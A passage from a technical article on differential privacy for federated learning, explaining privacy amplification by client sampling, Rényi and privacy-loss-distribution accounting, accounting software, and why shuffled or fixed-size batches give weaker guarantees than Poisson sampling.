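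Its privacy proof considers two cases, depending on whether the algorithm picked the one record that differs. Adding a consistent equation at most halves the set of solutions, so it at most doubles the probability of each remaining solution. Averaging over whether the record was picked reduces this factor of 2 to at most 1 + 2p/(1 − p), which is below 1 + ε when ε is at most 1/2. An inconsistent equation would leave no solutions, and the resulting failure would reveal its presence, so the algorithm is also designed to fail half of the time.

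Adam Smith, who co-wrote that paper, stated the idea as an "amplification" lemma in a 2009 blog post. Under this lemma, a procedure with ε = 1 has ε = 2q when run on a sample drawn at rate q. Li and colleagues extended this to any ε and to non-zero δ. At q = 0.1, their formula reduces ε = 1 to 0.159, while Smith's gives 0.2. Their work started from k-anonymity, an older approach that publishes a record only if at least k people share it. They showed that a careful version of k-anonymity satisfies differential privacy when random sampling comes first.

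Papers differ on who should get credit for the theorem. Talwar and colleagues cite the 2008 paper. Balle and colleagues credit Li and colleagues with the first proof of the tight bound, and list the 2008 paper among earlier works that used loose bounds, together with Chaudhuri and Mishra (2006) and Beimel, Kasiviswanathan and Nissim (2010). The account by Balle and colleagues seems fairer, as Li and colleagues themselves describe the lemma as implicit in the 2008 work. Balle and colleagues then used one method to derive bounds for several sampling schemes, and proved the main ones tight. *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024) goes further by using details of the particular mechanism, and recovers their guarantee as a looser special case.

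### Why nobody may see the draw

The step where Q cancels requires that the observer not know which rounds include the client. The proof compares P₁, the distribution for the 1% of rounds in which the client takes part, with the whole of Q. If the observer can identify those rounds, the proof can compare P₁ with only 1% of Q.

Suppose the system publishes each round's list of participants, and use zero-out, so that being on the list is not itself secret. In the 99% of rounds without the client, the two datasets give identical outputs. In the remaining 1%, the observer can compare P₁ with Q directly, so M's full ε applies. The overall guarantee is (ε, qδ), which means sampling reduces δ but not ε. In the running example at δ = 0.00001, ε ≈ 3.1 with a public list, compared with 0.20 with a secret one. Under add/remove, the list reveals more, because the client's name can appear on it only if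 the client is in the dataset, so δ can be no smaller than 0.01.

Partial leaks about the draw also weaken the guarantee, because q is the probability that the client took part given everything else the observer knows about the draw. If an internet provider sees a phone upload a large file at the right moment and estimates a 50% chance that it took part, ε for that observer is about 3.5. Whether a real system can hide the draw from its own server is a separate problem.

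The uncertainty also has to come from the system's own random choices, because later releases can remove an observer's uncertainty about the data. Li and colleagues show this with two outputs. One reports whether the number of records is odd, and the other reports the same fact, but flipped if a certain person is in the data. An observer who doesn't know the number of records learns nothing about the person from either output alone, but can combine the two to find out whether the person is in the data. Making new random choices in every round avoids this problem. If the server instead drew 100 clients once and kept them for all 1,000 rounds, the formula would apply only once, to the total ε, and would reduce it from about 630 to about 625.

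### What the draw may depend on

The proof requires the other clients' chances of taking part to be the same whether or not client i is in the dataset, and whether or not client i is selected. Giving each client a 1% chance of selection does not by itself ensure this.

Suppose a system flips one coin for everybody, so that all 10,000 clients take part with probability 0.01 and otherwise nobody does. An observer who sees the updates of the other 9,999 clients in the sum then knows that client i also took part, so the sampling does not lower ε. A milder version of this problem could arise if phones in one region are only available at the same hours. Seeing a phrase typical of that region in the sum would raise the odds that any particular phone from there took part.

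The sampling rates can also leak information if the server computes them from the clients' data. If a client changes the other clients' rates by joining, it affects the output even in rounds where it isn't sampled, so the output in those rounds no longer has distribution Q.

However, a client's sampling rate may depend on its own data, provided the draw stays secret. Talwar and colleagues consider a survey of error codes in which most devices have no error to report. The efficient design samples devices with errors more often, so a reply suggests an error to anyone who can see who replied. The design is sound if participation is hidden, though devices with errors get less amplification because they take part more often.

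### When some clients are likelier to take part

If client i takes part with probability qᵢ, the proof still holds with qᵢ in place of q, so each client has its own ε′. A guarantee that covers every client has to use the largest of these probabilities. *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) shows this for a version of DP-SGD that samples small groups more often, to counter the known tendency of private training to reduce accuracy more for minority groups than for others.

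Their rule makes a group's sampling rate inversely proportional to its share of the data and keeps the average batch size fixed. In the running example, suppose 100 of the 10,000 clients write in a minority dialect. The rule gives each of them a 50% chance of taking part and everyone else about 0.5%, so each group supplies about 50 clients per round. At δ = 0.00001, ε for one round is then about 3.5 for the minority and 0.08 for the majority, compared with 0.20 for everyone under uniform sampling. The rule therefore weakens the privacy guarantee for the clients it is meant to help. The group shares must also be public or estimated privately, since otherwise the rates would depend on the rest of the dataset.

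Kulynych and colleagues tested the method on individual training examples. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, it narrowed the accuracy gap between groups by 40 to 60 percentage points at equal or similar ε but lowered overall accuracy by about 8 points. On iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs, overall accuracy dropped sharply. They attributed the drop to a very small minority group, which raised the largest sampling probability and weakened the guarantee.

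Clients in a federated system can end up with unequal participation rates even if nobody intends it. *Shuffled Model of Federated Learning* (Girgis, Data and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the system samples clients at random, and notes in a footnote that real selection also depends on availability, energy use and the time of day, which the model leaves out. A phone that charges every night will take part more often than one that doesn't. If some phones reach a rate of 5% while the average is 1%, a guarantee that covers every phone has to assume 5%, which makes ε for one round about 1.0 instead of 0.20.

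Girgis and colleagues also deal with two-stage sampling, in which the system samples clients and each chosen client samples some of its own records. The usual theorem doesn't justify multiplying the two rates to protect a single record, because records on the same phone can take part only in rounds when that phone does, so they needed a new proof. A guarantee for whole clients avoids this difficulty because clipping limits a phone's update to length 1, whichever records it uses. Sampling records therefore neither weakens that guarantee nor amplifies it further.

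## How is the gain added up over a whole training run?

One sampled round of the running example has ε ≈ 0.20 at δ = 0.00001. Adding up 1,000 such rounds gives ε ≈ 200 and δ = 0.01, which is far too large a δ for a system with 10,000 clients. For the whole run to finish at δ = 0.00001, each round's δ can be only a thousandth of that. At that smaller δ, the amplification formula gives ε′ ≈ 0.84 for a round and 840 for the run. This bound is valid but worse than the 630 that the same noise gives without sampling.

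A better-known rule doesn't help either. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, state the advanced composition theorem, by which k rounds with the same ε and δ have a total of

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')} + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

at a total δ of kδ + δ′. The square root is a large saving when each round's ε is around 1/√k or less. Here each round's ε is 0.84, and the second term alone exceeds 1,000.

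Both rules start from a single (ε, δ) pair per round, which ignores how often each kind of output occurs. Most outputs reveal almost nothing about whether a particular person's data was used, and many are weak evidence for the wrong conclusion.

### The moments accountant

The privacy loss of an output o is L = ln(P(o)/Q(o)), where P and Q are the output's distributions with and without the client. As before, the comparison depends only on x, the noisy sum measured along the client's update. In the running example, the loss is −0.004 at x = 0, 0.034 at x = 2, and 0.64 at x = 5, which is rare. The total loss over a run is the sum of the losses from each round.

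Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, bounded this sum with a method they called the moments accountant. For a positive number λ, the accountant computes the log moment ln E[e^{λL}] of each round. Since the losses add, their exponentials multiply, and the log moments add. Markov's inequality then limits how often the total loss can be large:

$$\Pr[L > \varepsilon] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda L}]}{e^{\lambda\varepsilon}}.$$

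The probability that L exceeds ε is always a valid δ. For each λ, setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a guarantee, and the accountant outputs the smallest of these ε values. Abadi and colleagues found that values of λ up to 32 were enough for their purposes.

With q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues obtained ε ≈ 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the strongest general composition theorem. With 40,000 steps, the figures were 2.55 and 24.22. The training algorithm and its noise were the same in both calculations, so the difference came entirely from the proof.

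The method later became part of Rényi differential privacy. The Rényi divergence of order α equals the log moment at λ = α − 1 divided by λ, so bounds on the divergence also add up over rounds.

### The Rényi cost of one sampled round

Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, give an exact formula for Gaussian noise with Poisson sampling. For a whole-number order α, one round costs

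$$\varepsilon(\alpha) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_{k=0}^{\alpha}\binom{\alpha}{k}(1-q)^{\alpha-k}q^{k}\exp\!\left(\frac{k(k-1)}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

To derive it, let Q be a bell curve centred at 0 and P₁ one centred at 1, both with standard deviation σ. The likelihood ratio P₁/Q at x is r = exp((2x − 1)/(2σ²)). With sampling, the client's presence changes the distribution from Q to the mixture P = (1 − q)Q + qP₁, so P/Q = 1 − q + qr. We compute the Rényi divergence from the average of (1 − q + qr)^α under Q. The binomial theorem expands this power into terms in r^k, and completing the square in the Gaussian integral gives the average of r^k as exp(k(k − 1)/(2σ²)).

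Order 2 is short enough to work out by hand. Under Q, r averages 1 and r² averages e^{1/σ²}, so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[(1-q+qr)^2\right] = (1-q)^2 + 2q(1-q) + q^2e^{1/\sigma^2} = 1 + q^2\left(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1\right),$$

and ε(2) = ln(1 + q²(e^{1/σ²} − 1)). In the running example, this is ln(1 + 0.0001 × 1.718) ≈ 0.00017.

The terms linear in q cancel because r averages 1, leaving a privacy loss proportional to q². Halving the sampling rate divides a round's order-2 privacy loss by four, whereas it halves a small ε in the single-round formula. The privacy gain from sampling over many rounds comes mostly from this quadratic dependence on q.

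The formula applies to models with any number of parameters, because the comparison reduces to one dimension as before. Mironov and colleagues also show that an update shorter than the clipping bound can't cause more privacy loss than one at the bound. They show that swapping P and Q never gives a larger divergence for Gaussian noise, so the formula covers both directions of the privacy definition.

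### The total for the running example

A guarantee of order α over T rounds converts to ordinary differential privacy by the rule

$$\varepsilon = T\,\varepsilon(\alpha) + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1},$$

which is the Markov bound above with λ = α − 1. Every order gives a valid total, so the designer can calculate several and keep the lowest. For T = 1,000 and δ = 0.00001, the results are as follows.

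| Order α | Cost of one round | 1,000 rounds | Conversion term | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00017 | 0.17 | 11.51 | 11.68 |
| 4 | 0.00036 | 0.36 | 3.84 | 4.20 |
| 7 | 0.00071 | 0.71 | 1.92 | 2.63 |
| 8 | 0.00089 | 0.89 | 1.64 | 2.54 |
| 9 | 0.00178 | 1.78 | 1.44 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 0.03827 | 38.27 | 1.28 | 39.55 |

Order 8 is the best whole number, with ε ≈ 2.5. Almost two thirds of that total is the conversion term.

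The jump at order 10 comes from the last term of the sum, q^α exp(α(α − 1)/(2σ²)). This term rises from about 0.00014 at order 8 to 0.35 at order 10 because the exponent grows with the square of α, which eventually outweighs the decrease in q^α. High orders heavily weight very rare outputs that almost prove the client took part, and sampling offers little protection against those.

A client who takes part in exactly ten rounds, all known to the observer, has ε ≈ 18 by the exact calculation given earlier. Rényi accounting gives a slightly higher ε, which is the one to compare with 2.5. Without sampling, each round of Gaussian noise adds α/(2σ²) to the Rényi bound (Cyffers, Bellet and Basu, 2023, *From Noisy Fixed-Point Iterations to Private ADMM for Centralized and Federated Learning*), so ten rounds add 5α. The resulting ε is lowest at α ≈ 2.5, where it is about 20.2. The client contributes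 equally often on average in both cases, so the difference between 20.2 and 2.5 comes from keeping the rounds secret.

### When each round depends on the last

The calculation multiplies averages as if the rounds were independent, but the model after round 1 determines what clients compute in round 2. An unusual first output therefore changes all later updates.

The bound still holds because clipping limits each update to length 1, whatever the current model is. Take two rounds, with outputs x and y. The likelihood ratio of the pair is the ratio for x times the ratio for y given x. For every fixed x, the second ratio raised to the power α has an average of at most exp((α − 1)ε₂(α)). This bound doesn't depend on x, so it can be taken outside the average over x. The remaining average, of the first ratio raised to the power α, is at most exp((α − 1)ε₁(α)). Multiplying the two bounds adds ε₁(α)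 and ε₂(α), and repeating the argument covers 1,000 rounds. Abadi and colleagues include the dependence on earlier rounds in their theorem by giving each round all earlier outputs as an extra input.

The argument assumes that every round uses fresh coin flips and fresh noise, and that the designer fixes q, σ and the number of rounds in advance. Abadi and colleagues chose to fix them because earlier work had shown that choosing privacy parameters in response to outputs can invalidate the usual totals. A system that adapts these parameters during training needs either a privacy filter, which stops training before it exceeds a preset budget, or a privacy odometer, which keeps a running total that remains valid at any stopping point. Stopping early because the model looks good enough is safe if the decision uses only the noisy outputs and the operator reports ε for all the planned rounds.

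### Keeping the whole distribution of the loss

The Rényi total of 2.54 is valid but not tight. An accountant can do better by computing the full distribution of the privacy loss, called the privacy loss distribution, and reading δ from it directly:

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1-e^{\varepsilon-L}\right)_+\right].$$

Only losses above ε count, and those barely above it count very little. The Markov bound gave all of them full weight and also overestimated Pr[L > ε].

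A privacy loss distribution describes one pair of datasets, while the guarantee has to hold for all neighbouring pairs. Zhu, Dong and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function*, solve this with a dominating pair: two distributions P and Q whose hockey-stick divergence, at every threshold, is at least as large as that between the outputs on any neighbouring datasets. The pair need not come from any real dataset. For Poisson sampling with Gaussian noise, removing a client has the dominating pair

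$$P = (1-q)\,N(0,\sigma^2) + q\,N(1,\sigma^2), \qquad Q = N(0,\sigma^2),$$

and adding a client has the same pair in reverse order. The accountant composes each direction separately and reports the larger δ. Zhu, Dong and Wang point out that earlier work using only the first pair had, strictly speaking, proved privacy only for removal.

They also prove that dominating pairs compose. If a pair dominates each round whatever the earlier outputs were, then T independent draws from P and T from Q dominate the whole run. The condition has to hold at thresholds below 1 too, where ε would be negative, because a round with a negative loss can offset one with a positive loss. (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, whose work bears on other sampling schemes, show that a worst case for one round need not be the worst case for many.)

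The last step is to find the distribution of the sum of 1,000 independent losses, which is the convolution of their separate distributions. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela, 2019) computes this convolution with the fast Fourier transform. The accountant rounds the possible losses to a grid, lists their probabilities and transforms the list. Convolution becomes multiplication after a Fourier transform, so the accountant raises every entry to the 1,000th power and transforms back.

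Rounding losses to a grid introduces errors that could make the total too low. According to Google's *Differential privacy accounting by connecting the dots* (2022), an older method in Google's accounting library avoids this by rounding every loss up, but that adds a small excess in every training round. *Connect the Dots* (2022) replaces this method with the best possible approximation that never understates the loss. It chooses probabilities on the grid so that the hockey-stick curve is exact at the grid points and straight between them. Since the true curve is convex, the straight lines never lie below it.

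Gopi and colleagues shift the rounded distribution so that its mean stays the same. The rounding errors from different rounds then partly cancel, so the total error grows with √T instead of T, where T is the number of rounds. With a grid step of 0.0001 and 1,000 rounds, the total could reach 0.1 if all the errors were in the same direction. Their bound gives a chance of less than one in ten billion that the total exceeds about 0.02. The accountant allows for this error by reporting both an upper and a lower limit on the true ε.

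In the running example, the total privacy loss over 1,000 rounds has a mean of about 0.08 and a standard deviation of about 0.4. Its full distribution gives ε ≈ 1.8 at δ = 0.00001. A tighter conversion from Rényi divergences, which Zhu, Dong and Wang use in their experiments, gives about 2.1 at order 8. The gap between the converted and exact values is much wider for one round, where the simple conversion gives 1.3 at best and the exact value is 0.20.

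No conversion can remove the gap entirely. The bell curves and biased coins compared earlier satisfy the same Rényi bound, but Zhu, Dong and Wang calculate that at δ = 0.3, ε is 0.277 for the curves and 0.471 for the coins. A conversion that is valid for the coins must therefore give at least 0.471 for the curves too.

Another shortcut uses the central limit theorem to treat the total privacy loss as exactly Gaussian. In the running example it gives an ε of about 1.6, which is too low. Gopi and colleagues also found that it significantly understated ε in a test with q = 0.001 and σ = 0.8, while Rényi accounting significantly overstated it. Sampling makes large losses rare but not negligible, and the Gaussian approximation understates their probability. Understating ε makes a published guarantee false, which is worse than the waste caused by overstating it. The survey *An information theorist's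 tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes the saddle-point accountant, which applies the theorem more carefully by first reweighting the distribution towards the large losses that matter.

### How ε responds to sampling, noise and rounds

The next table changes one setting of the running example at a time. It uses the simple Rényi conversion with the best whole-number order, so anyone can check it with the formula above.

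| Setting | Total ε |
|---|---|
| q = 0.01, σ = 1, T = 1,000 | 2.54 |
| q = 0.005 | 1.58 |
| q = 0.02 | 4.95 |
| T = 250 | 1.87 |
| T = 4,000 | 4.64 |
| σ = 2 | 0.86 |
| σ = 0.5 | 16.86 |

Doubling q or quadrupling T roughly doubles ε. This matches a theorem by Abadi and colleagues, under which ε grows in proportion to q√(T ln(1/δ))/σ when the noise is large enough. Reducing q or T lowers ε by less than the theorem implies, because the conversion term remains even when the rounds add almost nothing to ε.

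Because ε grows roughly in proportion to q√T, halving q and running four times as many rounds keeps ε about the same. In this example, ε is 2.31 instead of 2.54, and each client takes part in 20 rounds on average instead of 10. But each round has half as many clients, only 50, so the noise in the average update doubles.

Noise has a stronger effect than the proportional rule implies. Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies ε by more than six, because the order-2 privacy loss depends on the factor e^{1/σ²} − 1, which is 0.28 at σ = 2, 1.72 at σ = 1 and 53.6 at σ = 0.5. When the noise is small, a single round can reveal that a client took part, and spreading its participation thinly over many rounds does little to hide it.

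For the same reason, it is unsafe to divide σ by q and treat the run as 1,000 rounds with every client taking part and 100 times the noise. This shortcut gives ε ≈ 1.2 in the running example, a third below the correct 1.8. In effect, it replaces e^{1/σ²} − 1 with 1/σ², which is accurate for σ = 4 but far too small for σ = 0.5.

Mironov and colleagues prove a simple bound of 2q²α/σ² per round, but it holds only for q up to 1/5, σ of at least 4, and orders α below a limit that depends on q and σ. Ignoring those conditions and using the bound at order 10 in the running example would give 0.002 per round, about a nineteenth of the true privacy loss.

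Multiplying the unsampled ε by q also gives the wrong answer. The result is too low for one round (0.044 instead of 0.20) and too high for the whole run (6.3 instead of 1.8).

### Accounting software

Several open-source programs do these calculations. Feldman and Shenfeld (2026), in *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT*, describe the Fourier method as the standard way to analyse DP-SGD. (Their own accountant is for schemes that fix how many times each client takes part.)

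Google's dp_accounting library offers a privacy-loss-distribution accountant, which is generally tight but can be slow, and a Rényi accountant, which is faster but not tight (Google, *Privacy Accountant*, 2026). Both use add/remove adjacency by default. The user describes the training run as a series of events, such as 1,000 repetitions of Gaussian noise with σ = 1 under Poisson sampling at q = 0.01.

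The two accountants support different sets of events. Google's *Source code for dp_accounting.pld.pld_privacy_accountant* (2021) handles Poisson sampling with Gaussian or Laplace noise. It also handles a variant that cuts off oversized batches and uses Gaussian noise. Ganesh (2025) gives a newer analysis of this variant. The accountant returns an error for fixed-size samples, although the library has a separate event type for them.

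Microsoft's prv_accountant implements the method by Gopi and colleagues and uses the same sampled Gaussian model. It is limited to δ above 10⁻¹⁰ because ordinary computer arithmetic becomes unreliable for smaller values.

Opacus, a library for private training, draws batches by Poisson sampling so that the training matches what the accounting assumes, according to its introduction to advanced features. Its API reference lists a Rényi accountant and a Gaussian one. The Gaussian accountant relies on the central limit approximation, so its estimate of the privacy loss can be too low to support a published claim.

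Flower, a framework for federated learning, counts whole clients instead of training examples. Flower Labs' *RdpAccountant* is a wrapper around Google's package. Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.supercore.privacy_accounting* (2026) permits only three combinations of sampling and neighbouring datasets:

- Poisson sampling with add/remove
- a sample of fixed size, drawn without replacement, with replacement of one client
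- no amplification, with add/remove

Any other combination produces an error. The running example is the first case, with a population of 10,000 and an expected sample of 100. The program assumes that the population stays stable during training. It can check before a round whether that round would exceed the privacy budget.

These checks apply only to the description the operator enters. An accountant given q = 0.01 and σ = 1 returns the same ε whether the server selected each client independently at random or took the first 100 phones that responded.

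## What happens if batches are not drawn by Poisson sampling?

An accountant that assumes Poisson sampling gives a valid ε only if training uses Poisson sampling, and most training code doesn't. It usually shuffles the dataset at the start of each epoch (a full pass through the data) and cuts it into batches of equal size. Abadi and colleagues did this in 2016 for efficiency, but to simplify the analysis they assumed that an independent coin flip decided whether each example joined a batch. Ponomareva and colleagues call the practice of shuffling the data but computing ε as if the batches were Poisson sampled common but inaccurate.

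Poisson sampling can be impractical. It needs random access to the whole dataset, which is slow when the data don't fit in memory. Its batches also vary in size, and some machine-learning compilers recompile whenever the input changes shape. In federated learning, it may likewise be simpler for the server to select a fixed number of phones, such as 100. Most research on the mismatch between the sampling used in training and the Poisson sampling assumed in the privacy analysis concerns training examples on one computer, but the mathematics is the same when a client's clipped update replaces an example's clipped gradient.

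### Why shuffling hides so little

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* compares Poisson sampling with shuffling over one epoch of 10,000 rounds, using zero-out neighbours. At δ = 0.000001 and σ = 0.5, Poisson sampling gives an ε below 1.96, while shuffling gives one above 10.99. If the order of the data were public, ε would be about 11.00, so shuffling adds almost no privacy. With more noise (σ = 1.3), ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

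Shuffled batches have a fixed size, so a client who joins a batch takes another client's place. Suppose the model has one parameter, an epoch has 100 batches of 100 clients, and every client but one sends −1. Each of the 99 batches without that client sums to −100. The client's own batch sums to −98 if the client sends +1, and to −99 if the client's update is replaced by zero. In both cases this batch has the highest sum before noise is added, so an observer can look for the highest noisy sum and concentrate on that round. Poisson sampling avoids this because it selects each client independently of the others.

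To get a number out of this, consider an observer who answers yes when the highest sum, measured upwards from −100, exceeds a threshold C. With M batches and Φ for the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, the chances of a yes are

$$p_1 = 1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{C-2}{\sigma}\right)\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{C}{\sigma}\right)^{M-1}, \qquad p_0 = 1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{C-1}{\sigma}\right)\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{C}{\sigma}\right)^{M-1},$$

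with the client's update and with a zero in its place. For any ε, δ must be at least p₁ − e^ε p₀. This covers one observer and one dataset, so the true privacy loss could be larger. It can't exceed the loss for a public order, because shuffling never weakens a guarantee. Between those two limits, nobody has a tight answer for shuffling.

*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extends the bound to several epochs. Some programs shuffle once and keep the order, so a client participates at the same point in every epoch and an observer can average over the epochs. The formula then holds with σ/√E in place of σ, where E is the number of epochs. The running example has ten epochs of 100 rounds. With one persistent shuffle, the formula gives ε ≈ 18 at δ = 0.00001, the same as if the whole schedule were public, compared with 1.8 under Poisson sampling. A fresh shuffle in every epoch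 should give a smaller ε than 18, but the bound is already about 4 after the first epoch.

When ε is large and δ correspondingly tiny, shuffling, or even a fixed public order, can have a smaller δ than Poisson sampling. Under Poisson sampling, a client can by chance take part far more often than average, and this possibility dominates δ in that range. But the guarantees people usually want to publish have smaller ε and larger δ, and there Poisson accounting greatly overstates the privacy of a shuffled run.

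None of these schemes gives meaningful privacy with too little noise. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* proves that one shuffled epoch of M rounds needs σ of at least 1/√(2 ln M) for meaningful privacy. For M = 100, this threshold is 0.33, and below it some observer can tell whether the client took part with false positive and false negative rates both at or below 28%. The threshold falls only to 0.23 for 10,000 rounds. The same limit applies to Poisson sampling, up to constant factors.

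### What auditors measured

These lower bounds come from artificial datasets, and one might hope that real training leaks less. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, tested this by playing a guessing game many times. In each game, a challenger trains with either a target record or a zeroed one, and an adversary guesses which from the noisy outputs. The adversary computes how likely the outputs are in each case, averaging over the batches in which the target could sit, and answers according to the ratio. The error rates then give an estimate of the smallest ε consistent with them, using 95% confidence intervals. (They chose the best threshold on the same games they scored, which is standard practice but makes the stated confidence slightly generous.)

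They first audited a simplified mechanism that only sums numbers and adds noise. One of its settings matches the first epoch of the running example, with 100 rounds, σ = 1 and δ = 0.00001. For that setting, Poisson accounting gives ε = 0.73, but the audit measured an ε of at least 4.01 over a billion games. For comparison, ε is 4.4 for a client certain to take part in one known round.

For actual neural networks, the result depended on how much the adversary controlled:

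- An adversary who could insert only the target's gradient found far less leakage than the worst case.
- One who could also insert a single gradient into each of the other batches found clear violations when batches were small. For a small image classifier with a Poisson ε of 1.0, the audit measured 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000.
- One who controlled every gradient was in the position of the simplified audit, and found gaps of up to four times.

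Differential privacy is meant to protect against even the last kind of adversary, so a published ε must hold against it, although nobody expects to meet one in practice because it would ruin the model. For the settings of one published model, trained on the Places-365 photographs with a stated ε of 7.53, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 13.54. For the settings of another, trained on the CIFAR-10 images with a stated ε of 6.24, they measured 6.39, an excess of only 2%.

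Poor shuffling weakens privacy even further. Some programs form the batches first and shuffle only their order, and others shuffle only part of the data at a time. Annamalai and colleagues found one of these two variants in 2.6% of the public repositories for non-private training that they examined. Where Poisson accounting gave an ε of 0.1, they measured 1.00 for the first variant and 0.29 for the second.

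### Batches of a fixed size

Instead of shuffling, a server could draw exactly 100 of the 10,000 clients at random in each round. The rounds are then independent, as they are under Poisson sampling, and each client still has a 1% chance of being selected in each round.

Lebeda and colleagues prove that under add/remove, fixed-size batches need exactly twice the σ of Poisson sampling for the same guarantee. As with replacement, the sum can change by 2 instead of 1, because a client who enters the batch displaces another. With fixed-size batches, the running example therefore has the same ε as a Poisson run with σ = 0.5, which is 16.86 instead of 2.54 by the simple Rényi conversion.

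At high sampling rates, halving the effective noise only roughly doubles ε, but at low rates the increase can be far larger. Lebeda and colleagues give an example with 10,000 rounds, q = 0.001 and σ = 0.8:

| δ | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with fixed-size batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 1.19 | 17.48 |
| 0.000001 | 0.96 | 15.26 |
| 0.00001 | 0.80 | 12.98 |
| 0.0001 | 0.64 | 10.62 |

A designer also cannot make up the difference by tolerating a larger δ. Even at a thousand times the smallest δ in the table, fixed-size batches have about nine times the ε that Poisson sampling has at that smallest δ.

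Lebeda and colleagues also found mistakes that can occur even when the accountant and the sampler match. One is to compose only the direction, adding or removing a client, that is worse for a single round. Suppose a mechanism outputs one bit, which is 1 with probability 3/4 if a certain client is in the batch and 1/4 if not, and the client is sampled with probability 1/2. For a single round, removing the client is always worse. After two rounds, at e^ε = 4/3, adding the client requires a δ of 0.229, while removing it requires only 0.167. At e^ε = 2, the order is reversed. An accountant that composed only the removal direction would therefore understate δ at e^ε = 4/3, so it has to compose both. Lebeda and colleagues conjecture that this precaution is never needed for Gaussian noise, but they have not proved it.

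Replacement is harder to handle. In each round, the client's old update may point against everyone else's while its replacement points with them, or vice versa. Over k rounds this gives k + 1 combinations to check, and nobody has proved that one of them must be the worst. Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela stated that fixed-size and Poisson sampling have identical privacy curves under replacement, but Lebeda and colleagues show that this is wrong. Their attempt at a tighter accountant for Gaussian noise in this setting did not generally beat Rényi accounting, which Flower's program uses for fixed-size samples.

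Their advice is to use an accountant for the sampler that actually runs and, where this isn't practical, to disclose the difference.

### Poisson sampling with a cap

The main engineering objection to Poisson sampling is that batch sizes vary. A program can fix the batch size at a maximum B and pad smaller batches with zero-weight dummy examples, which leave the sum unchanged. Chua and colleagues generated such batches for a dataset of about 46 million advertisements. They randomly drew the list of rounds each example would join, then used a distributed program to group the examples by round, so no machine had to hold the whole dataset.

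Occasionally a batch has more than B members, and the program must drop some. A full batch behaves like a fixed-size one, because a client who gets in displaces another. Chua and colleagues treat any overflow as a failure and add T(1 + e^ε)Ψ to δ, where T is the number of rounds and Ψ is the probability that a batch overflows. In the running example, a cap of 150 would add about 0.008, hundreds of times the total allowed δ of 0.00001. A cap of 170 would add about 0.0000004, which is acceptable, but each round would then have room for 70% more clients than it uses on average.

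Ganesh found a less wasteful analysis for the case where the program chooses at random whom to drop. Imagine that the observer is told whether the other clients alone fill the batch. If they don't, the client can join without displacing anyone, and the round is an ordinary Poisson round with sensitivity 1. If they do, the client can get in only by pushing someone out, and the sensitivity is 2. The client's chance of ending up in such a full batch is

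$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Bin}(n,q)\ge B+1]}{\Pr[\text{Bin}(n-1,q)\ge B]}\cdot\frac{B}{n},$$

where n is the number of clients and Bin(n, q) is the number of heads in n coin flips. The accountant computes a privacy loss distribution for each case and mixes them in proportion to how often each occurs.

With a cap of 150, the other clients fill the batch about 1.7 times in a million rounds, so the doubled sensitivity applies so rarely that the result stays close to the plain Poisson figure. Ganesh's formula reduces to Poisson sampling when B is so large that no batch overflows, and it gives the doubled noise of fixed-size batches when every batch overflows. Both extremes are tight under add/remove adjacency.

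The bound depends on n, which is public under zero-out but not under add/remove. The add/remove guarantee therefore holds only between a dataset of a stated size and the same dataset with one client deleted. Ganesh recommends against using the add/remove version when other private releases use the same data.

There is little reason to avoid Poisson sampling for the sake of accuracy. Chua and colleagues trained models to predict clicks on advertisements, and at the same σ, capped Poisson sampling and reshuffling every epoch did about equally well. When they added the extra noise that their lower bound shows shuffling needs, shuffling did worse than Poisson sampling at small ε and slightly better at large ε. This second comparison favours shuffling, because a valid guarantee for it might need still more noise.

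Without noise, capped Poisson sampling did worse than shuffling. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because selecting each example independently leaves some out, about 37% of them in a one-epoch run. Over the ten epochs of the running example, the expected share of clients never chosen is less than one in 10,000.

### Giving every client the same number of rounds

Poisson sampling also selects some clients much more often than average. In the running example, about 30 of the 10,000 clients take part in 20 or more rounds, at least twice the average. Random allocation removes this variation by having each client take part in exactly k of the T rounds, chosen uniformly at random and independently of other clients. In the running example, k would be 10 and T would be 1,000. Some papers call this scheme balanced iteration subsampling. Because clients choose their rounds independently, batch sizes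 still vary and one client's participation doesn't displace another's.

It seems that less randomness should mean less privacy. Dong and Özgür (2026), in *Less Random, More Private*, argue the opposite. They consider every scheme in which each client draws a schedule x independently from some distribution, with k rounds on average. When σ is very small, the privacy loss of a run is approximately

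$$L \approx \frac{|x|}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\langle x, w\rangle}{\sigma} + \ln \Pr[x],$$

where |x| is the number of rounds in the schedule and w is standard Gaussian noise. Large values of L determine δ, so a good scheme avoids them.

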